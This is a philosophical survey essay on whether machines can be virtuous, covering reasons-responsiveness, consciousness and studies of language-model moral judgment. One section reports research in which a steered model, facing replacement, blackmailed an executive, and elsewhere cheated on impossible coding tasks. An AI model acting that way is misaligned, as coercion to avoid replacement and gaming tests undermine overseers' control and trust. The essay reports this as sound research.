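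It's also doubtful that a virtuous person must be able to explain herself. McDowell's kind person may be inarticulate, and when arguments run out she may only be able to say "Don't you see?" Hasselberger, in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, likewise treats virtue as know-how that nobody can codify, and finds Annas's account too intellectual. He is equally critical of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose account of skill he finds not intellectual enough. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, finds a more modest idea in Annas, that intelligence guides a virtuous act even though the agent doesn't think through every step again.

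It seems more plausible to require only that the friend recognise a relevant change, not that she give a full explanation. She may be unable to state any principle about funeral speeches, but if Daniel mentions the memorial on Sunday, she should realise that she now has to say something about the name.

Being able to explain an act is not enough for virtue either. A flatterer could explain very well why "It was lovely" works on grieving people. Annas (2023) acknowledges a related difficulty in saying how vice differs in structure from a skill, since some vices seem to involve intelligence and application.

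### Practical wisdom as recognition

Stenseke requires only that an agent learn from experience to recognise situations and outcomes. He uses words such as "know" and "understand" as functional terms and says that his agents do not know things in the ordinary sense. What they have is closer to *techne*, the Greek word for craft or know-how. The word is awkward here, because the ancient philosophers Annas discusses thought that craft required a grasp of principles.

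Daniel's case shows how much recognition can achieve and where it can go wrong. On the evening before the funeral, Daniel smiles with relief at the lie. The lie causes harm the next day, when Marta hears the wrong name. If the outcome network scores only Daniel's immediate reaction, the agent will learn to lie on both days. To learn the difference, the agent has to connect Marta's distress with the answer it gave the previous evening.

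Stenseke outlines two forms of reflection that could help. In *retrospective* reflection, the agent stores its situations, acts, outcomes and rewards, and searches them for patterns. In *proactive* reflection, it tries out possible acts in an internal simulation and learns from the imagined results. An agent that simulated the funeral before answering Daniel would have an expectation about what the lie would lead to, which would help determine its answer. Having such an expectation, which the agents in BridgeWorld did not, is already part of what people mean by understanding a situation.

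Ferreira (2020), in *Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence*, argues that judgments of virtue also require appreciating what the numbers in a machine learning system refer to. A network might learn that input 17 goes with output 4 without connecting either number to grief. Ferreira treats this appreciation as a matter of degree and proposes a scale for AI systems modelled on the stages by which people acquire virtue. The relevant capacities include perception, imagination and foresight. On this scale, an agent that simulates a funeral would presumably rank above one that only classifies speeches.

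Some philosophers would reject any such scale for unconscious machines. Semler (2025) cites Himma's view that understanding requires consciousness. If Himma is right, the obstacle to machine virtue is a lack of consciousness, and better training would help only if it could make machines conscious.

### Virtue without knowledge

Julia Driver denies that virtue always requires knowledge. In *The Virtues of Ignorance* (2001), she describes virtues that do not require the agent to know that she is acting rightly, or that even require her to be ignorant. These include modesty, blind charity, impulsive courage and some kinds of forgiveness and trust. On her account, a modest person somewhat underrates herself despite the evidence. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) quotes her example of an Albert Einstein who considers himself a great physicist, but not the greatest of the twentieth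 century.

Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue*, concludes that a virtue is simply a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. If so, a network could have a virtue without understanding anything, provided it had such a trait.

A friend with blind charity, the disposition not to see other people's defects, would notice nothing wrong with Daniel's speech. She would sincerely say "It was lovely", so she wouldn't be lying. But she would also praise it the evening before, when the truth would let Daniel correct it, and Marta would hear the wrong name. Suppose 95 out of 100 such questions come after the event, when a comforting answer does 1 unit of good, and 5 come beforehand, when each comforting answer does 5 units of harm. The total is 95 − 25 = 70 units of good, so blind charity passes Driver's test even though it fails Daniel when he asks beforehand.

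A program that answered every question about a speech with "It was lovely" would have the same record. Driver could deny that the program has a character trait, but would then have to say what a character trait involves besides a good record.

*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* raises a different objection. If the modest person lacks valuable knowledge about herself, her modesty is not a virtue. If she lacks only trivial knowledge, such as how long she can endure a mild itch, she can still have practical wisdom. The first claim is open to dispute, since a trait can have a drawback and still be good overall. The paper's reply is that friends usually try to correct people who underrate themselves, which suggests that they don't think the mistake is good.

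Even if Driver is right about modesty, her example gives little support to the case for machine virtue. The modest Einstein is wrong about one thing but understands a great deal else. His modesty also consists partly in what he believes about himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* points out that people who are not modest can act as if they were, so behaviour alone cannot define modesty. A network isn't modest just because it has learned to add "I could be wrong" to its answers. Driver's examples suggest that someone can have a virtue despite particular gaps in their knowledge, but they don't show that a system with no understanding could have one.

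### Understanding as part of the role

On the inner-role version, a defender of machine virtue can agree that kindness requires understanding and include it in the role. The friend's understanding consists partly of connections between her states. She believes the speech is over, and if she learned about the memorial, she would change her mind about what to say. She wants Daniel to get through the day, and she knows what a wrong name means to a girl who has lost her father. If a machine's states were connected in these ways, they would realise the same role. Whether training can produce states connected in these ways is then an empirical question, which uncodifiability does not settle.

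Jackson and Pettit's method of specifying the role is supposed to end in definitions that contain no moral words. McDowell would object to this because he thinks we can see what unites a virtuous person's actions only by grasping, from within, how she views particular situations. Howard and Muntean draw on both sources without resolving this conflict.

A functionalist could give up on defining the role without moral words and describe it in terms that require moral judgment, such as "notices when somebody needs comfort more than correction". People who can recognise such situations would then have to judge whether a machine plays the role, because no formula could settle it.

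They would need to test it on details that nobody had listed in advance. For example, a tester could have Daniel ask his question at the reception and mention in passing that his niece Marta is standing beside him. A machine that had learned only to comfort people would say, "It was lovely." One that understood the situation as the friend does might say, "It was lovely, and I'm so glad Marta was here to hear it."

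## Whether virtue needs acting for reasons

A machine could notice everything that matters at a funeral and still comfort a mourner only because comforted people give it higher ratings. Hardly anyone would call that kindness. Immanuel Kant made a similar point in 1785 with a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price, even children. The shopkeeper does what honesty requires, but only because a reputation for fairness is good for business.

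A critic who thinks that honesty takes more than this could be asking for any of three things:

1. *Acting as the reasons require.* The shopkeeper gives the child the right change.
2. *Responding to the features that are the reasons.* He gives it to her because the money is hers.
3. *Grasping those features as reasons.* He sees that the money being hers counts in favour of giving it to her.

Kant's shopkeeper acts as the reasons require without responding to them. A small child may respond to a reason without knowing what a reason is, as when she returns a dropped coin because it belongs to someone else. A thief may recognize that a purse belonging to someone else is a reason not to take it, and still take it.

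Suppose that a language model handles refunds for an online shop, and the shop has charged a customer called Rosa twice for one lamp. A model that cares only about profit will refund her if she is likely to complain. To tell it apart from a model that responds to what the shop owes her, a tester has to vary the debt and the profit separately:

| Case | Model that responds to profit | Model that responds to the debt |
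|---|---|---|
| Rosa paid twice and may complain | Refunds | Refunds |
| Rosa paid twice and will never notice | Keeps the money | Refunds |
| Rosa bought two lamps, used both, and threatens a bad review unless she gets money back | Refunds | Keeps the money |
| Rosa bought two lamps and is happy | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |

The models differ only in the two middle rows, but that is enough for even the input–output version of machine virtue to exclude Kant's shopkeeper, as it excludes the fearful trader. It still can't distinguish a model that grasps why Rosa should have her money from one that merely responds to the double payment, unless those two would also behave differently in some situation.

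### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

The most detailed accounts of responding to reasons come from theories of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that a person is responsible for an act when the process that produces it, which they call a mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own. The capacity to recognise reasons, and to act differently when they differ, is called *reasons-responsiveness*.

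On their account, the mechanism has to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and some of them have to be moral reasons. A model that sees a reason to return an overcharge of $20 or $40, but not one of $30, would fail. This is easy to check in a network, because a tester can try hundreds of amounts while keeping the weights exactly the same. With people, it is notoriously unclear what counts as the same mechanism from one situation to the next. (Networks don't escape the problem entirely. If the system prompt tells the model to protect the shop's margins, the prompt is arguably part of the mechanism.)

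The requirement that the mechanism *react* to reasons is much weaker. The same mechanism need only lead the agent, in some possible situation, to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza require so little in order to hold weak-willed people responsible. A shopkeeper who pockets the child's change, but would hand it over if a policeman were watching, could have done better and deserves the blame. Most trained networks would probably meet this requirement, but so do most cheats, so meeting it is no evidence of virtue. An honest agent has to react to reasons about as dependably as it recognises them.

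Finally, the mechanism has to be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must come to see, on suitable evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. A language model will readily write "I'm sorry, that was my mistake", but it may do so only because training rewarded apologies. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the ability to interpret blame and respond to it properly as something engineers should want in a military robot, but a robot could have that ability without accepting that the blame was fair.

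*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If the refund model reasons like a consumer advocate in one conversation and like a debt collector in the next, it is hard to say which way of reasoning is its own.

### Whether a designed agent can be its own

Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership condition partly to deal with manipulation, such as a scientist secretly installing a mechanism in somebody's brain. Training a network looks a little like both this kind of manipulation and bringing up a child.

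Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks that artificial agents normally aren't moral agents because they aren't both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. An imagined "moral decision machine" shows that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons. But this machine, like many others, depends on moral deference, which means taking one's moral verdicts from someone else. A shopkeeper who phoned his sister before giving anyone change might never cheat a customer, but the honesty would be mostly hers. Gudmunsen also argues that designed systems generally lack autonomy, though some special kinds of design may produce it. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising route is to let artificial organisms evolve until they are both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons.

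Howard and Muntean also wanted to evolve moral machines, but their plan might not satisfy Gudmunsen. If evolution selects networks for agreeing with human labels, the surviving networks' verdicts still come from the people who wrote the labels.

The complaint about deference fits a machine that looks up other people's verdicts whenever it acts, but it fits a trained network less well. The refund model doesn't consult anyone when it acts. The model did learn from other people's judgments, but honest shopkeepers learned that way too.

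Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, make a similar reply to the argument from design. Parents supply a child's genes and much of its education, so a condition that excludes machines because of how they came about will exclude humans too. The comparison is limited because parents can't reverse a grown daughter's honesty overnight, whereas the shop's owner could retrain the refund model that quickly, which makes its honesty precarious. Until the owner retrains it, though, the model's responses come from its own weights.

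Gudmunsen is concerned with moral agency, and counts being responsible for what one does as part of it. Virtue may require less. People can doubt whether a kind man deserves credit for a temperament he owes to loving parents without doubting that he is kind.

### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons at all. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person making each decision. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises their view, using such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions just as well as people. The argument goes roughly like this:

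1. Whoever decides to kill somebody in war should decide for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes either a belief and a desire that together produce the act, or an attitude of taking some fact to count in favour of it.
3. A machine can have none of these states.
4. So a machine that kills does it for no reason, which counts against using the machine.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first premise with the case of a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who shoots only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Although his conduct is faultless, most people would still be uneasy about sending him. They don't think this unease settles the matter, because a machine that made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might still be the better choice.

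Simpson considers the argument unsound. The racist's motive clearly bears on whether he is a just man, even if one can doubt that it makes deploying him wrong when everyone he shoots is a legitimate target. The first premise is therefore easier to defend in a theory of virtue, so most of the dispute about machine virtue is over the third premise.

Behdadi and Munthe quote the claim that an artificial intelligence "could never possess phenomenal consciousness, phronesis [practical wisdom], or the intuitions" that good moral reflection needs. They answer that saying a machine could never have practical wisdom begs the question unless an independent argument supports it. Beliefs, desires and the other parts of rationality can be understood as dispositions, and on that reading stock-trading programs and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, already seem rational within their narrow fields.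 Behdadi and Munthe think moral competence could be dispositional too.

As stated, this reply sets too low a bar for rationality. Behdadi and Munthe ask only for "an adequate stimulus and response pattern", which a giant lookup table could supply. The inner-role version offers a better answer to Purves and his colleagues. If the refund model believes that the shop charged Rosa twice, that belief should not only trigger a refund but also affect what the model tells her, how it corrects the accounts, and whether it checks the other customers who paid that afternoon. Desires would need similar connections. An engineer can look for these connections, so evidence could then count against the third premise.

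Free will is harder to treat this way. Behdadi and Munthe note that people who demand it of machines mostly ignore the long dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism. They also suggest that people might reasonably credit a machine with independence if it showed the same signs of independence that people recognise in each other. But they would rather stop looking for conditions of moral agency altogether and ask how far people should include machines in practices such as holding someone responsible.

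### The consciousness requirement

An objection that is harder to answer is that acting for moral reasons requires *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". On her view, an agent must "feel the pull" of reasons to respond to them, and one that has never felt pain or pleasure can't properly understand why hurting people matters.

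In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) examines whether each capacity that moral agency seems to need could exist without any feeling. One of these capacities is responding to moral reasons, which has three parts. Suppose Aleks can go home by a short path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, where he would injure nobody. He has to notice that the possible injury is morally relevant, count it against the short path, and be able to choose differently because of it.

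According to Semler, acting for moral reasons doesn't require feeling. People often learn that somebody is in pain by being told, and they sometimes weigh considerations dispassionately when deciding what to do. A belief doesn't have to feel like anything to guide action, as when somebody packs a passport because they believe that Switzerland is a country. A desire can be a state that works together with beliefs to produce action. An agent that believes helping a stranger is right, and desires to do what is right, can therefore help for a moral reason.

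Véliz could reply that all these people have at least felt something. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. But the reply is incomplete, because having felt sadness doesn't give somebody an understanding of depression, and people see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like. Semler concludes that defenders of the requirement must explain what a small amount of experience adds. The argument concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that any existing machine has these capacities.

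Gudmunsen rejects the requirement for another reason, arguing that people competently judge whether non-humans are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious, so consciousness can't be what people are judging. This is less convincing than Semler's argument, because people could tell gold from brass long before they knew about atomic numbers, even though atomic number is what makes something gold.

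For a functionalist, the question depends on how to judge a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but feels nothing. If such a being is possible, it would fill the whole functional role of honesty, so a functionalist about virtue has to call it honest. Readers who find that absurd have a reason to reject functionalism about virtue, however well a machine behaves.

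### Responding to reasons without knowing it

Nomy Arpaly argues that people can respond to moral reasons without believing that they are reasons. Her best-known example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery and finds that he can't turn him in when he has the chance. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing, so he thinks he is doing wrong. On Arpaly's reading, he helps Jim because he has come to see him as a person like himself during their time together. Since Jim's humanity is also what makes helping him right, Huck deserves praise even though he misjudges his own conduct.

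If Arpaly is right, praiseworthy action doesn't require recognizing one's reasons as reasons. This helps the case for machine virtue, because a network would not need a correct theory of its own conduct, or even the concept of a reason. Arpaly's view also fits McDowell's view that a kind person may lack the concept of kindness.

Huck's case helps less than it might seem to. Huck has beliefs, hopes and a friend, and Arpaly thinks he acts out of concern for what actually matters. An automatic till responds to the amount a customer has overpaid when it gives her change, but nobody praises it. So responding to the right feature isn't enough, and the refund model would also need something that plays the role of Huck's concern. Semler points out that philosophers like Arpaly typically deny only that people have to be *aware* of their reasons in a particular case, and don't usually say that an agent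 could do without consciousness altogether.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers have started to test whether language models respond to moral reasons or only produce acceptable answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the first moral competence and the second moral performance, and cites a warning by Haas and colleagues that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. One way to test this is to change a single feature of a case, morally relevant or irrelevant, and see whether the model's judgment changes.

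Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added short emotional stories to moral questions, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In one test, the model chose between two actions. In the clear cases, one action was obviously better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring him. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that a small Llama model would choose the better action by about 30 percentage points on average. This resembles the effect of finding a dime, which made telephone callers more likely to help.

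Much of that effect may have nothing to do with emotion. Compared with neutral stories, such as one about getting ready for work, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the better action by at most 9 points in any of the four models, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind. Emotional tone clearly mattered in another test, in which a small Gemma model judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones, so the model was responding partly to things unrelated to what those people did, such as a bad smell.

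Three of the four text models that Shaw and colleagues tested were small, with 3 or 4 billion weights, and in the test with two actions the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Tests that ask larger models to name the relevant features have had better results, though not at first. In each of two experiments in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), nearly 600 people compared answers from six models with answers from members of the public. The models did as well as people or better on tidy cases from earlier research, but three of the six were worse at picking out what mattered in new cases full of irrelevant detail.

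These differences were modest. The scores imply that judges would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the human one about 58% of the time on the tidy cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time on the messy ones. The human standard was also higher than a typical person's answer, because the researchers chose the best of several people's answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

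A year later, much of the same team reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, first without distractions and then with irrelevant details, unrelated chat histories or the stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. The models listed the morally relevant features each time, and a program measured how similar the lists were in meaning. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) likewise finds that models can identify morally relevant facts and weigh them at least as well as human experts.

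Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is different from sensitivity. A model that answered every case with "honesty, harm and fairness" would get a perfect score. The average could also hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and each has a match of 0.85 in its list for the distracted version. If the distraction makes the model omit the one fact that decides the case, and that fact's closest remaining match is 0.6, the average falls only to 0.825.

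Naming a reason is also different from acting on it, as the thief shows. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared what 13 models said with what they chose, and found that some gave high-minded justifications for choices that reflected much cruder moral thinking. *Position* (2026) cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, which found that existing evaluations do not test whether a model's reasoning supports its final decision. So the experiments on listing features show that many models can find the reasons, but not whether they act on them.

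Researchers can come closer to an answer by changing a relevant feature and following its effect inside the model. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and ran them through 14 open models. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Suppose a model's preference for "good" over "bad" is +3 for comforting and −1 for mocking. The researchers run the model on "mocking" but replace one head's output with its output for "comforting". If the preference rises from −1 to 0, that head accounts for one of the four points of difference.

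In every model, a group of ten heads helped to produce the moral verdict. Removing these heads reduced the preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios written by other researchers, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. This is good evidence that the verdicts depend on what happens in the case, through states inside the model.

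But the same heads played the same role when the fault was rudeness, imprudence or bad reasoning, and much the same role even for phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person. Many of the internal features that had seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally" in the prompt. A test of the refund model should therefore reword the records as well as change the debt, in case the model is responding to a word like "duplicate".

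The models could still be responding to moral reasons even though they use shared machinery for different kinds of judgment. Some psychologists think that people also judge theft and bad manners with one general capacity, and Huck didn't need to classify Jim's humanity as a *moral* consideration to respond to it. The models could also tell the kinds apart. When Liga and colleagues asked what a case was a matter of, the models' top answer matched human annotators' 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models they tested for this, interfering with the internal direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2% to 11%. So the information that a case is a moral one affects the verdict, but only slightly.

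These experiments all test judgments, but the same method would work for the refund model, which has to move money. A tester can vary the debt and the profit and see which one the refunds follow. Such tests can establish whether a model acts as the reasons require and, with enough variations, whether it responds to the features that are the reasons.

Whether they can also show that a model grasps those features as reasons depends on what grasping is. Semler takes it to mean using a fact as a consideration for or against an action, which a test can look for. Suppose Rosa writes that she has noticed the second payment but wants the shop to keep it, because she has heard about the flood in the stockroom. She still paid twice, but that no longer counts in favour of a refund. A model that had learned only to match refunds to double payments would send her the money, while one that used the debt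 as a reason would thank her and keep it. If Véliz is right that an agent has to feel the pull of its reasons, no such test could settle whether a model grasps them, because a zombie, which feels nothing, would respond in the same way.

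## Whether virtue needs feeling and choice

Irene lives in a nursing home and is losing her memory. About twenty times a morning, she asks what time lunch is. One nurse answers kindly each time and doesn't mind. Another answers just as kindly but has to fight the urge to snap. By Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control, only the first nurse is virtuous, because her feelings match what she does. A care robot could also answer kindly every time, but it has no irritation to overcome and presumably no affection for Irene, so it doesn't quite resemble either nurse.

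### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued in 2022 that robots can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous. On their reading of Aristotle, a virtuous agent does the right thing, with the right feelings and in the right way. They think current AI plainly fails the feelings requirement because it has no feelings. Defenders of machine virtue will call that requirement human-centred, so Constantinescu and Crisp set it aside and argue that machines also fail the other two.

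Constantinescu and Crisp discuss right action with the case of a child in the path of a vehicle. A passer-by could push her to safety, and so could a stone that happened to roll down the hillside. They allow that a robot trained to protect children acts more like the passer-by. But saving the child *virtuously* also requires acting for the right reasons and from a firm disposition. They grant that machines may soon meet two of Aristotle's three conditions for acting virtuously, knowledge and choosing the act for its own sake. They deny machines only the third, a firm character, because character has to be judged over a whole life.

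It is strange to deny that machines can have a firm character. Many language models lack one, but an engineer can make a network's dispositions as permanent as she likes by freezing its weights. The home could also review every morning the robot has spent with Irene, which it can't do for a nurse.

Constantinescu and Crisp divide "the right way" into the right reasons and the right circumstances. A virtuous person's reasons have become part of her, so she doesn't have to work out each time whether to be kind, whereas a network calculates its answer from what it learned in training. She also judges circumstances with a practical wisdom that comes from her own history and her idea of a good life, and a machine can have at most an apparent version of that wisdom.

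The claim about reasons is hard to reconcile with what they have already granted. A machine that comforted Irene for the sake of comforting her would be acting for the right reason. Their better point is that a virtuous person's inclinations agree with her choice. This agreement is the difference between the two nurses, and a robot with no inclinations can't have it. So right feeling, the requirement they set aside, matters most.

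### A thin definition and a full one

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, draws on the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas to reach a similar conclusion, but first considers whether a machine could meet a minimal definition of virtue. On this definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, and having it makes the agent better at what it does. Tabaczek thinks a machine might meet this definition, and gives the example of a spelling-correction program that starts to recognise words and irregular verb forms that were not in its dictionary.

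Few people would call that program virtuous in the way Irene's nurse is. Under the thin definition, the robot that robs drowning people also counts as virtuous, as long as it gets better at robbing.

On Aquinas's full account, virtue requires much more. Moral virtues involve the passions, and each produces "a certain pleasure or sorrow" as well as good acts. The intellectual virtues include a grasp of first principles, such as the principle that good is to be pursued, and wisdom about God as the first cause. All of these virtues belong to an immaterial rational soul, in a being whose nature directs it towards its own final good, whereas a machine has only the goals its engineers gave it.

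A reader who doesn't believe in immaterial souls can reject most of this case against machines, but accepting the part about passions requires no theology. As a compromise, Tabaczek himself suggests either speaking of "machine prudence" when, say, a medical system reliably picks the right therapy for a patient, or inventing separate words for such traits.

### Emotion concepts in a language model

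Constantinescu and Crisp assumed that machines have nothing like feelings. Anthropic researchers have since found something in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that plays part of the role of feelings (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character felt that emotion. They extracted one vector per emotion, much like the persona vectors for character traits, from the model's activity on these stories, and removed patterns that also vary in unemotional text.

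The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. When the researchers raised the reported dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded happy.

Steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, if the model would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile".

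Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one scenario, it played an office assistant that learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

| Steering (strength 0.05) | Rate of blackmail |
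|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, and it showed fewer moral qualms. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad.

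On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. It often wrote in a composed tone while it cheated. Someone who judged the care robot's state by its friendly voice could be misled in the same way.

The results for the "loving" vector come closest to Aristotle's view of virtue. Turning the vector up made the model sycophantic, and turning it down made the model harsh. For example, when a user believed their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences work. The model encouraged the belief with the vector turned up and was blunter than usual with it turned down. So something that works a little like affection can be excessive or deficient, and the kind answer lies in between.

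### Why this doesn't show feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results don't imply that the model experiences anything. A model that predicts text has to track emotions, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. They point out that the same method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and a hunger vector would convince almost no one that the model was hungry.

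The model also uses the same vectors for the user, for people in stories and for itself, depending on whose words it is processing. The researchers looked for a lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the emotion in 39% to 83% of test cases, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with hardly any emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form they didn't find, or the model might refer back to earlier text whenever somebody's feelings are relevant.

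The experiments show that certain states influence the model's conduct. People can accept that whether or not they think the model has feelings, so none of this shows that the model feels nothing.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the states don't even function as emotions. Like functionalists, the two psychologists require neither consciousness nor a biological body. They would credit a frightened crowd with collective fear if its attention narrowed and its decisions sped up. But they think a system has an emotion only if it interprets its situation flexibly and then reorganises how it works as a whole. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and readies them to run. They see no such reorganisation in the model, only a learned concept that affects what it writes.

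They also object that a fixed vector for fear is unlike anything in the brain, where the same emotion looks different from one occasion to the next. That shouldn't worry a functionalist, who expects different systems to realise a role differently. The point about reorganisation is more serious, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure attention or speed of decision, so we can't conclude from their results that neither changed. In some transcripts, the model interrupted itself and jumped between plans in capital letters when steered away from calm, which suggests a change. Researchers could check whether a "desperate" model attends less to warnings in its inbox, or reasons more briefly before it acts.

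### Whether character needs a body, a past and a self

If the care robot ran on such a model, its "loving" vector might well be active when it answered Irene. Patience would also have to last all morning, and to be the robot's own and not just a feature of the sentence it was producing. Zare proposes three conditions for turning passing emotional states into a character:

1. *A regulated body with something at stake.* Some internal variables must affect whether the system can carry on, and must change what it attends to and does. The body need not be flesh. A robot can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, but it can't ignore a flat battery.
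2. *Continuity over time.* Past events must change how the system evaluates new ones. A log that it can search is not enough.
3. *A unified self-model.* The system must treat certain limits, commitments and past acts as its own, and they must not change with every new prompt.

Zare argues that each of the three is necessary for character and that together they are enough, though the character could still be bad. But Zare concedes that their necessity is "argued rather than demonstrated", and it is doubtful in at least two cases.

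Courage seems to require having something at stake. A robot that goes into a burning room to fetch Irene is hardly brave if nothing that happens there can matter to it. It is less clear why honesty or fairness would need this. Tabaczek mentions that angels could be argued to be virtuous, and an angel has no body to regulate. Whether or not angels exist, the idea of an honest one isn't contradictory. Having something at stake can also make conduct worse, since a robot that cared about its battery might leave Irene on the floor while it recharged. Zare accepts that a self-preserving machine can be dangerous.

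Irene is a counterexample to a strong version of the second condition. She can't remember breakfast, but she still shares her biscuits and is kind to new residents. Her kindness has outlasted her memory of being kind. Zare comes close to accepting this, agreeing with Incao and colleagues that a continuing self rests on something more basic than stored episodes. But Irene became kind over a long life, so her case leaves open whether someone could *acquire* a virtue without memory. Gratitude and loyalty probably need memory even after they are acquired.

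The third condition is the most plausible, at least in a modest form. An honest agent has to keep track of what it believes and what it has told people, or it could never correct a mistake. The vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are used for any speaker, which is some evidence that its emotional states aren't organised around a self in this way. Shame and integrity need a richer sense of self, but it isn't obvious that every virtue does.

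Zare has also proposed three experiments. One compares an agent that really can run out of something, such as computing time, with an agent that only reads that it is running out. If scarcity matters to the first agent in the required way, real scarcity should reorganise its planning in a way that the description alone does not. Sofroniew and colleagues report a suggestive transcript in which the "desperate" vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens (pieces of text) of its budget. But the model was reading and writing about the limit, so the words alone could explain the activation. Zare's comparison would help separate the effect of a real limit from the effect of reading about one.

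Another experiment would steer a system away from its normal state for a while, then stop and see whether it returns. Any system drifts back to some extent when the steering stops, so Zare wants a control that behaved identically beforehand but for a different reason, such as following a prompt. Suppose that a robot trained to be patient and a robot prompted to be patient both score 0.8 for patience, and an engineer holds both at 0.2 for an hour. If the trained robot then recovers to 0.75 and the prompted one only to 0.4, the trained robot holds the trait more firmly. If both recover to 0.75, the test has found no difference in how firmly they hold it. A cruel robot could also recover its cruelty, so people still have to judge whether the state a system returns to is good.

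The last experiment would follow an agent over a long period while it uses a memory, and then withhold the relevant memories. For example, the care robot might learn over several months that Irene grimaces when it lifts her too fast. If it can no longer access its records of Irene but still lifts a new resident more slowly when he grimaces, the experience has changed the robot itself and not just its records.

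### Whether machines can choose

Aristotle also thought that a virtuous person chooses what she does. In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) describe a voluntary act as one that originates in an agent who knows what she is doing and why. They argue that machines can't act voluntarily because a machine can only find the best means to a goal that comes from outside it, and can't choose the goal itself.

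But Aristotle said something similar about people. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Sison and Redín treat flourishing as a first principle of ethics that nobody can prove, so on their view people don't choose their ultimate end either. People can still rethink what flourishing involves. A nurse may decide that Irene's dignity matters more than the washing schedule, or that she herself should leave nursing. Stenseke's agents couldn't do anything like this because their goals were fixed.

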